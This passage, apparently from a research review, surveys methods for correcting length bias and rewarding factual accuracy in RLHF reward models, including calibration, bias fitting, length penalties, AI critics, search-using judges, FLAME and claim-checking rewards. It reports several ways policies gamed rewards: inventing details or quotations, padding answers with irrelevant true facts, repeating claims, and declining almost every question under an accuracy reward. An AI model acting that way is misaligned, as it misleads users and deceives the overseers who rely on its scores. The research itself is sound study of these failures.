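Lamparth and colleagues found a weakness in this correction. A curve fitted to answers from many prompts mixes how scores change with length among answers to one prompt with how scores differ between prompts. Suppose two answers to an easy question have 100 and 120 words and both score 1, while two answers to a harder question have 300 and 320 words and both score 3. Length doesn't affect the score among answers to the same question, yet a line fitted to all four answers rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting that line puts the 120-word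 answer about 0.2 below the 100-word one, so the correction creates a bias against length.

To test whether this happens in practice, they had five reward models each pick the best of 64 answers to the same prompt, with and without calibration. Across all prompts together, calibration appeared to work, reducing the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. The next table shows the correlation among answers to the same prompt. Its last column shows how often an AI judge preferred the calibrated model's pick to the original pick, after adjusting for length.

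| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Judge preferred calibrated pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

Four of the five reward models ended up penalising length. The effect on the chosen answers was small and mixed. On school maths problems, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mainly because accuracy with the AllenAI model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers used the same standard value of γ for every reward model, and tuning it might have improved the results. Fein and colleagues' probe method, which some of the same researchers had developed, brought the correlation closer to zero for all five reward models on the general prompts.

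Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also fit a curve, but use it to retrain the reward model. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. A small neural network then learns to predict its scores from length alone. Because the network can't see the text, its prediction R̂ captures only the part of the score that goes with length. Finally, they continue training the reward model to minimise

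preference loss + |ρ(R, R̂)|

where ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the network's predictions. The first term keeps the scores in line with people's choices, and the second pushes them away from anything that length could predict. The two models take turns, eight steps each, so that the network can track whatever bias remains.

In the fitted curve, scores rose steadily with length for short answers, more slowly for medium ones, and erratically for long ones. A fixed penalty per token would therefore penalize long answers for a bonus they mostly don't receive.

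The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter reward model on preference pairs from Anthropic. The table shows how often it agreed with the label:

| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8% | 80.1% | 58.7% |
| ODIN | 70.3% | 78.7% | 60.0% |
| Bias fitting | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.4% |

Bias fitting nearly closed the gap between the two kinds of pair, while ODIN hardly changed it. Overall agreement fell by 1.8 percentage points, partly because, as with Singhal and colleagues' balanced data, the test labels still favoured longer answers (in 58% of pairs). Some of those longer answers presumably deserved to win, but there is no way to tell which from the labels.

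### Pairs that vary length and content separately

Balancing the data failed on one of Singhal and colleagues' collections, possibly because its longer answers were also more detailed. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, address this by creating two kinds of training pairs. The first kind has answers with similar content but different lengths. For example, both answers might explain the same three causes of baldness, one in 40 words and the other in 120. The second kind has answers with similar lengths but different content, so one might give three causes and the other a single cause, each in 80 words. A reward model trained on both kinds can learn to score answers for their content instead of their length.

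According to Lamparth and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with such a reward model had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.0% for one trained with the ordinary reward model, and it wrote shorter answers. The gain is large but has been shown in only one small model family. The length-adjusted test of the reward model itself used only pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so it could not have revealed a new bias against length. This training also separates content from length without separating true content from false, so a reward model could learn to favour an answer that gives three causes over an answer that gives one without learning to detect that one of the three is invented.

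### Correcting the evaluation

Most of these results rely on length-controlled AlpacaEval, which applies the same kind of correction to the test instead of the reward. It uses a regression to predict the AI judge's choices from several factors, including the difference in length between the answers. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with that difference set to zero. The correction is incomplete, since one model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when researchers changed only how long they told it to make its answers.

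The length-controlled win rate also still measures a judge's preference. If a correction made a model's answers shorter and more certain-sounding, and the judge liked certainty, the win rate would rise whether or not the answers were true.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when training penalises length. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had found to penalise hedging. They subtracted the per-token penalty from this reward, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained the model with four random seeds at each setting.

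The models then answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated the probability that each answer was right. They also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
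| Trivia accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53–0.58] | 0.52 [0.47–0.57] | 0.41 [0.29–0.52] |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78–0.82] | 0.82 [0.80–0.83] | 0.84 [0.82–0.85] |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But with λ = 8 the model also got many more trivia questions wrong and reported slightly higher confidence in its answers. The lower AUC shows that its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty changed none of this noticeably, so the penalty caused the damage. Checking only length and multiple-choice accuracy would not have revealed it.

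The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting for one bias shifts the training pressure onto another. They suggest that hedging connects the two biases. This reward model already gives lower scores to answers with phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but", and a length penalty lowers those scores further because the phrases add tokens.

Dropping hedges explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, because it doesn't turn right answers into wrong ones. Something else must have changed too. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with lower accuracy accounting for 0.15 of the increase and higher confidence for only 0.04. The researchers did not check whether the penalised models refused or failed to answer more often, which would also have lowered their score, but they think this is unlikely.

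The reward model had other weaknesses that a policy could exploit. A different group of researchers audited it by rewriting answers without changing their length, then comparing the reward model's scores with the verdicts of a stronger AI judge. Of the 17 features they tested, the reward model rewarded 10 that the judge rated unfavourably. These included invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A length penalty would not discourage either, since both can replace true text of the same length. Nobody checked whether the policy trained with the penalty had learned to write them.

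The penalty did not clearly increase flattery. When the researchers challenged the trained models' correct answers, the models abandoned them 65% and 60% of the time with the penalty and 58% of the time without it, and these differences are within the uncertainty. An increase was plausible because answers that endorse a person's behaviour can be shorter. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the question.

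These results come from one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The drop in trivia accuracy is statistically significant, but the wide interval leaves its size uncertain. Training capped answers at 256 tokens, so the unpenalised model had little room to become wordy. The comparison therefore doesn't show that penalising length is worse than allowing the much longer answers that Singhal and colleagues observed.

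No one counted false claims in the models' ordinary answers. Cutting an answer from 204 tokens to 170 removes a sixth of the text. If the number of claims fell in proportion, the share that were false could rise by a fifth before the average answer contained more false claims. On the trivia questions, the error rate rose by about a third, from 44% to 59%, but errors in longer answers may not have risen as much.

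### Why a fixed test set can't reveal the shift

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers to check whether length still affects the scores. A small example shows why they can learn little from this test about the policy that training will produce.

Suppose that a reward model scores answers by

R = aL + bC

where L is length and C is confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Neither makes an answer better. If both follow normal distributions among the starting model's answers, with correlation ρ, then training to the optimum changes average confidence by

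(b + aρ) / β

The reward for confidence contributes b directly. The reward for length contributes aρ, because moving towards longer answers also changes confidence when the two are correlated. Removing length from the reward sets a to zero, which leaves a change in confidence of b / β.

Take a = 1, b = 0.5 and β = 1. The effect of the correction depends on how the starting model writes:

| Correlation between length and confidence | Change in confidence, original reward | Change in confidence, corrected reward |
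|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (longer answers hedge more) | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| +0.5 (longer answers sound surer) | +1.0 | +0.5 |

In the first row, the reward for length had been holding confidence down, so removing it lets confidence rise. In the last row, the same correction reduces overconfidence. Neither the original formula nor the corrected one changes from row to row, so each gives the same scores on a fixed set of test answers whichever row applies. Testing on that set therefore can't show the developer which row it is. The first row resembles the GRPO experiment, where confidence stayed level without the penalty and rose with it, though nobody measured this correlation for that model.

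Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even a tester who knows the true quality of every answer in a fixed set cannot always tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or removes something useful. The tester can tell them apart by comparing the policies trained with and without the correction, as long as the comparison covers both true quality and the other features that might have changed.

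Accuracy at ranking answers also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but training then behaves as if β had doubled. With β = 0.1, a score difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer by about 400. Halving the difference reduces the factor to about 20. A correction can change the overall scale of the scores, so a policy may change only because the reward became weaker or stronger relative to the KL penalty.

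### What the published corrections measured

The same researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found none that reported enough to establish success by this standard. In five, performance fell in at least one setting. Two of these, Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' probe, failed only in the new tests, and the probe still improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models. Another twelve works reported better results from the policy but did not track enough other features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the policy's true performance. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policy sounded.

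This is a demanding standard, and a method that hasn't met it may still work well. The review mainly shows that nobody has looked for the side effect that appeared in the GRPO experiment. Lamparth and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a correction to:

- train a policy briefly with the corrected reward, or have the reward model pick the best of many answers, and test the results;
- report changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness;
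- repeat the test with at least two different starting models;
- report how much the spread of the scores changed;
- if performance falls, try removing only part of the bias.

The last step helps identify the cause. If a weaker correction improves performance, the full correction was too strong. If no strength of correction helps, the feature probably carried useful information, and the developer should not have removed it. Even if a policy passes every check, the bias may have moved to a feature that no one measured.

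### Penalising length only in correct answers

A length penalty seems to do less harm when the reward also checks correctness. In 2026, researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on maths problems with known solutions. Wrong answers earned nothing, and correct ones earned

1 − α · sigmoid(z)

where z is the answer's length in standard deviations above or below the average for correct answers to the same problem, and the sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.4, a correct answer always earned more than 0.6. However short a wrong answer was, it could never beat a long correct one, and sounding sure earned nothing.

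The model's reasoning became much shorter, with little or no loss of accuracy on a hard mathematics competition. The researchers also had an AI judge compare its answers to 100 real chat requests with those of a model trained without the penalty. The judge found confident fabrications about equally often in both models' answers.

The penalty still made the model worse at some tasks. When asked to count the spelling mistakes in a long text that contained one, the original model was right 94% of the time and the penalised model 84%. In half of its failures, the penalised model had skimmed the text paragraph by paragraph instead of checking each word. It checked carefully again when told to work step by step. A more heavily penalised version often left out unchanged parts of a program that it had been asked to return in full.

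The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the correctness check caused their different results. The maths model reasoned at length before answering, so the penalty could remove a lot of text without changing the answer, and 100 chat requests are too few to reveal a small increase in fabrications. But the maths reward did avoid the most obvious danger, which is giving the policy credit for a short, wrong answer. To do the same for a biography or a question about stress, a developer would need some way to tell which answers are correct.

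## Helping raters check facts and rewarding accuracy directly

Other remedies try to help raters notice more errors, which a length penalty does not do. In the break-even calculation, adding a doubtful claim no longer raises the expected rating once raters notice a large enough share of the errors. Some remedies give human raters an AI critic or give AI judges a search engine. Others collect feedback on each sentence, or replace the rater's overall impression with a score for checked claims.

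### AI critics for human raters

In an early OpenAI study of critics, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries. A typical critique was that a summary had set a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

Raters then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they had hidden. Raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques, and they took about the same time either way.

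In the break-even calculation, the increase from 27% to 45% means that a claim must be at least 81% likely to be true, up from 69%, for adding it to raise the rating. A claim that is 90% likely to be true would still raise the rating, but by 0.46v instead of 0.68v. The critiques would therefore weaken the incentive to add such claims without removing it. Most of the critiques were also about omissions, and raters reported only modestly more inaccuracies, so ratings made with this kind of help could even favour longer summaries.

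Some critiques were wrong. The writers of the misleading summaries accepted similar shares of the flaws that raters reported with help (71%) and without it (73%). But raters with help reported more flaws, so they also reported more invalid ones, roughly 0.4 per summary compared with 0.2.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained with RLHF to criticise code. Raters can't easily judge a critique of a bug they can't find themselves, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written, recorded them, and then ranked critiques of the altered programs. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

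OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged, and some raters may have believed a mistaken critique.

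CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Its longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones, so critiques involve the same trade-off as the answers they assess. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts produced critiques about as thorough as its own, with fewer invented problems, though still more than people produced working alone.

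This depends on raters rejecting bad critiques. They may let many through, since the experts in the EduPanel study caught only 44% of an AI judge's planted errors. McAleese and colleagues did not train a chatbot on ratings made with critiques, because a proper comparison would have cost too much. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which could make RLHF worse.

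### AI judges that can search the web and run code

A critic that relies on its own memory may have learned the same falsehood as the model it is checking. Findeis and colleagues gave AI judges a way to check claims. To test the judges, they had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each of 100 factual questions. They then changed one to three names, numbers, dates or similar details in one answer and corrected any obvious errors in the other. In one pair, the first answer states that the Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys and that sabotage may have contributed to its lean, while the second states that it has eight storeys and leans because of the soil.

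The human raters agreed with the known answers 76.83% of the time, but that figure excludes the 18% of pairs they called a tie. They picked the more accurate answer in only about 63% of all pairs.

The AI system first decides which tools suit the answers. For factual text, it splits each answer into claims and searches the web for each one. For code or maths, it runs programs. A language model then reads the results and chooses the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge decides. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the correct answer with two different prompts:

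| Task | Prompt | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | Simple | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | Detailed | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | Detailed | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH (maths problems) | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH (maths problems) | Detailed | 88% | 93% |

On the factual answers, a better prompt helped almost as much as web search. With the detailed prompt, the judge writes its own answer before comparing the two it was given, which takes far less work than dozens of searches. Adding search then gained only two percentage points, or about two pairs out of 100.

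Tools helped the judge most with difficult programs. Without them, it did worse than guessing, because it usually preferred an incorrect program by GPT-4 to a correct one from the original dataset. Running the code largely corrected this.

The tools didn't always help. On 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, and the detailed prompt without tools did better. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4o judges already scored above 97%, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. GPT-4o did not improve notably on any of the four datasets when it was given a search engine and a code interpreter without the surrounding steps. The system also sometimes chose the wrong tool. For example, it might check the facts in two replies to a dangerous request and pick the more accurate one when it should have preferred the refusal.

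Errors in names, numbers and dates are also among the easiest to find by searching. The tool relies on the language model's reading of the search results and doesn't separately check whether a web page is reliable. Findeis and colleagues tested the judges' choices but not a policy trained on them, so it is unknown how much these gains would improve a chatbot.

### Feedback on each sentence

Finding a false sentence helps little if the rater can give only one verdict on the whole answer. Sachdeva and colleagues had their experts mark the exact passages that were wrong, irrelevant or incomplete, or that gave unhelpful references. For accuracy, each answer then gets a score of

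1 − (sentences with a factual error / all sentences)

and similar scores for the other qualities. An answer with one false sentence out of ten scores 0.9 for accuracy. The researchers also calculated an overall score by adding the four quality scores to a preference score, which is 1 if the expert preferred the answer and 0 otherwise, and rescaling the total to between 0 and 1. In that total, the false sentence costs about 0.02 and winning the comparison earns 0.2. A developer who collects separate scores and then averages them can easily lose the benefit.

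The answers did well on accuracy but poorly on completeness, so Sachdeva and colleagues trained a model to find passages with missing information and had language models use its feedback to revise their answers. People preferred the revised answers 84% of the time. But the feedback model detects only omissions, so it could make answers more complete without making them more accurate.

FactAlign, a method from 2024, trains a model for accuracy using labels on individual sentences. An automatic checker judges each sentence in the model's own answers, and training makes supported sentences more probable and unsupported ones less probable. Training also uses a similar signal for the whole answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested the published model on 190 questions. The FactAlign model made fewer unsupported claims per answer than the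 model it started from (12.0 instead of 14.7) and more supported ones (32.4 instead of 30.5).

When Amatya and colleagues trained a smaller model with the same method, it did slightly worse than before. They had left out the general preference data that the original method includes, and the FactAlign paper reports a small loss without that data. The sentence labels alone therefore don't explain the improvement.

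### FLAME's separate treatment of factual requests

Lin and colleagues found that models learn to invent details by imitating answers full of facts the models don't know. Their remedy, FLAME, has a language model first decide whether a request calls for facts, like one for a brief history of coffee, or doesn't, like one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

For factual requests, the SFT stage therefore uses answers that the model wrote before any fine-tuning, while for other requests it uses answers written by people. The DPO stage combines two kinds of preference pairs. In the first kind, the preferred answer is the one that follows the instruction better, as in ordinary training. In the second, used only for factual requests, it is whichever of the model's own answers has the largest share of supported claims.

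| Ordinary training → FLAME | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims per answer | 24.6 → 25.9 | 22.9 → 24.1 | 28.1 → 29.0 |
| False claims per answer | 35.0 → 28.5 | 34.6 → 25.5 | 26.8 → 22.2 |
| Factual precision | 42.3% → 47.9% | 41.6% → 48.7% | 52.9% → 58.9% |

An AI judge preferred FLAME's answers to those from ordinary training 51.2% of the time, so the gain in accuracy apparently didn't make the answers less helpful. Both kinds of pair mattered, since a model trained only on the accuracy pairs, after ordinary SFT, won just 40.8% of the time. FLAME also kept its answer about the actress Marianne McAndrew relatively short. Still, more than half of the claims in its biographies lacked support, and its precision remained below the model's 53.1% before fine-tuning.

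Amatya and colleagues retrained FLAME at the same size, 70 billion parameters. Precision on biographies was again higher than with ordinary training, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. The AI judge preferred FLAME's answers only 37.7% of the time. Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models, and OpenAI had retired the original judge, so Amatya and colleagues had to use substitutes for both. The substitutes may explain part of the difference, but the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness is now doubtful.

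### Why precision alone is a bad reward

FLAME collects its preference pairs before DPO begins, so they don't include answers the policy writes later in training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the claims in every new answer during reinforcement learning. The design of the reward then matters more, because the policy has many chances to exploit it.

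Suppose the reward is precision, F/T, where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number the checker supports. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if that claim is more likely to be true than the average claim so far. If a model starts with the facts it is most sure of, adding more can only lower its expected score, so its best answer is a single fact it is certain of.

Chen and colleagues used this reward instead:

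R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. It is meant to keep answers relevant. λ and μ set the weights of the last two terms.

The following table applies parts of this formula to the GPT-4o biographies from the earlier worked example, with 10 claims at 94.5% precision and 50 claims at 90.5%:

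| Reward | One certain claim | 10 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| F / T | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| F / (T + 1) | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| F / (T + 1) + 0.1 · log(1 + F) | 0.57 | 1.09 | 1.27 |

Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also halves the reward for an answer with a single fact. That probably helps to explain why their own test of the first term alone did not produce short answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

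| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

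Without the relevance term, the model could raise its score with true statements that didn't answer the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail term made this worse, which is why precision rose in the third row while the win rate fell.

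A reward for detail also restores some incentive to add doubtful claims. When λ is zero, adding a claim to the 50-claim biography raises the reward on average if the claim is at least 89% likely to be true. When λ is 0.1, that threshold falls to 80%. In the experiment with the relevance term in place, raising λ from zero to 0.1 increased unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0 per answer. Chen and colleagues set λ to zero for their main model, so its reward for detail comes only from the 1 in the denominator.

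These gains are much larger than FLAME's, but every figure comes from automatic checkers and AI judges. Chen and colleagues did not have people verify the answers, because of the cost. The checking also required 32 high-end graphics processors in addition to the 40 used for training, even though a faster version of the checker had cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds.

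### Rewarding what an answer should include

A count of supported claims can't show whether an answer has left out important ones. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a checklist for each question. Two AI models independently list the points a good answer should cover, and a third merges the lists. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points, and optional points count only once it has covered all of them.

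They compared this with a strict reward that is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise. Long answers rarely contain no false claims at all, so a strict reward strongly favours saying less. A third version of the reward combined the two:

0.5 · (every sentence supported) + 0.4 · (checklist score) + 0.1 · (preferred by an AI judge)

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
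|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 |
| Strict | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 21% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Strict | 51% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 15% | 0.53 | 34.5 |
| Combined | 38% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

With the strict reward, the DeepSeek model made fewer than half as many claims as before. Rewarding only the checklist had the opposite effect and made unsupported statements more common, as raters might if they value completeness and miss errors. The combined reward improved both support and coverage in both models. Qwen's gain in support was small, but the model also made over 50% more claims, and each extra claim is another chance for an answer to fail the strict test.

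None of these rewards helped when a model had to write biographies without source text. With every reward, almost none of the biographies were fully supported. Training can teach a small model to leave out facts it doesn't know, but can't easily teach it those facts.

Other recent methods try to close further loopholes. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that a model can exploit a simple penalty on the share of false claims. If an answer has eight true claims and two false ones, repeating the eight true ones cuts the false share from 20% to 11% without correcting anything. The method therefore groups claims that mean the same thing and checks one from each group. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks answers against a list of facts prepared in advance, then adds a length penalty and the score from an ordinary preference reward model to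 keep answers readable. The preference score could bring back the biases that the fact check is meant to avoid.

### Independent tests of accuracy rewards

Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of any of the five methods they tried, which included FLAME, FactAlign and Meta's reward. They also trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and tested it on biographies, general factual requests and two sets of short questions. No method clearly improved on the untrained model. The only significant gains were a very small one for Meta's reward on biographies and one for a method whose answers had shrunk to a few words.

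This is weaker evidence against Meta's reward than it sounds. The published training ran for about 3,700 steps, while Amatya and colleagues had the resources for only 400. They also trained only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In their attempt to reproduce Meta's results, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the original. The test shows that this reduced version of the training does little, but it doesn't show whether the full version works.

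They also found that, even with the relevance term, Meta's reward tended to be higher for answers with more irrelevant but true claims. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims. But the other methods that produced long answers had at least as many, so the brief training probably hadn't taught the model to add them.

An accuracy reward can teach a model to avoid answering. KnowRL, a 2026 method for short questions, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If an answer has probability p of being correct, attempting it earns 3p − 1 points on average, so answering earns more than declining only when p is above two thirds. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up declining almost every question. A run that followed the published recipe, with a supervised fine-tuning stage first and a lower learning rate, did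 not have this problem.

The published KnowRL model had a similar problem. On 500 difficult questions, its reported accuracy was 5.7%, compared with 2.0% for the model it started from. But it declined to answer 93% of the questions, and the accuracy figure excludes those. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

### Claims and questions that a checker can't judge

Every reward based on claim checking depends on finding the right source. Amatya and colleagues found that the source mattered more than the training method. When they rechecked claims in biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed.

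Two of the researchers also judged 300 claims. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims were in fact supported.

These false alarms affect training too. In the break-even calculation, adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim is at least 92% likely to be true, assuming the checker catches every false claim. If the checker also rejects 5% of true claims, the threshold rises to 96%. The false alarms act like a length penalty, and they are probably most common for obscure facts that few web pages mention. A model trained this way could learn to prefer well-documented facts to useful ones.

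Niwa and colleagues' professional annotators couldn't settle 29% of their claims from the available sources. Many requests also have no factual answer to check. The strict reward that Wang and colleagues tested cut Qwen3-4B's win rate on creative writing from 21% to 11%, while the combined reward raised it to 29%. FLAME avoids some of this damage by applying its accuracy pairs only to factual requests. Without this restriction, its win rate in one comparison fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

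A single answer can also mix the two kinds of content. For the question about coping with stress, a checker could search for John Zen and find no sign of him, but it would have more trouble deciding whether meditation is good advice for the person who asked.
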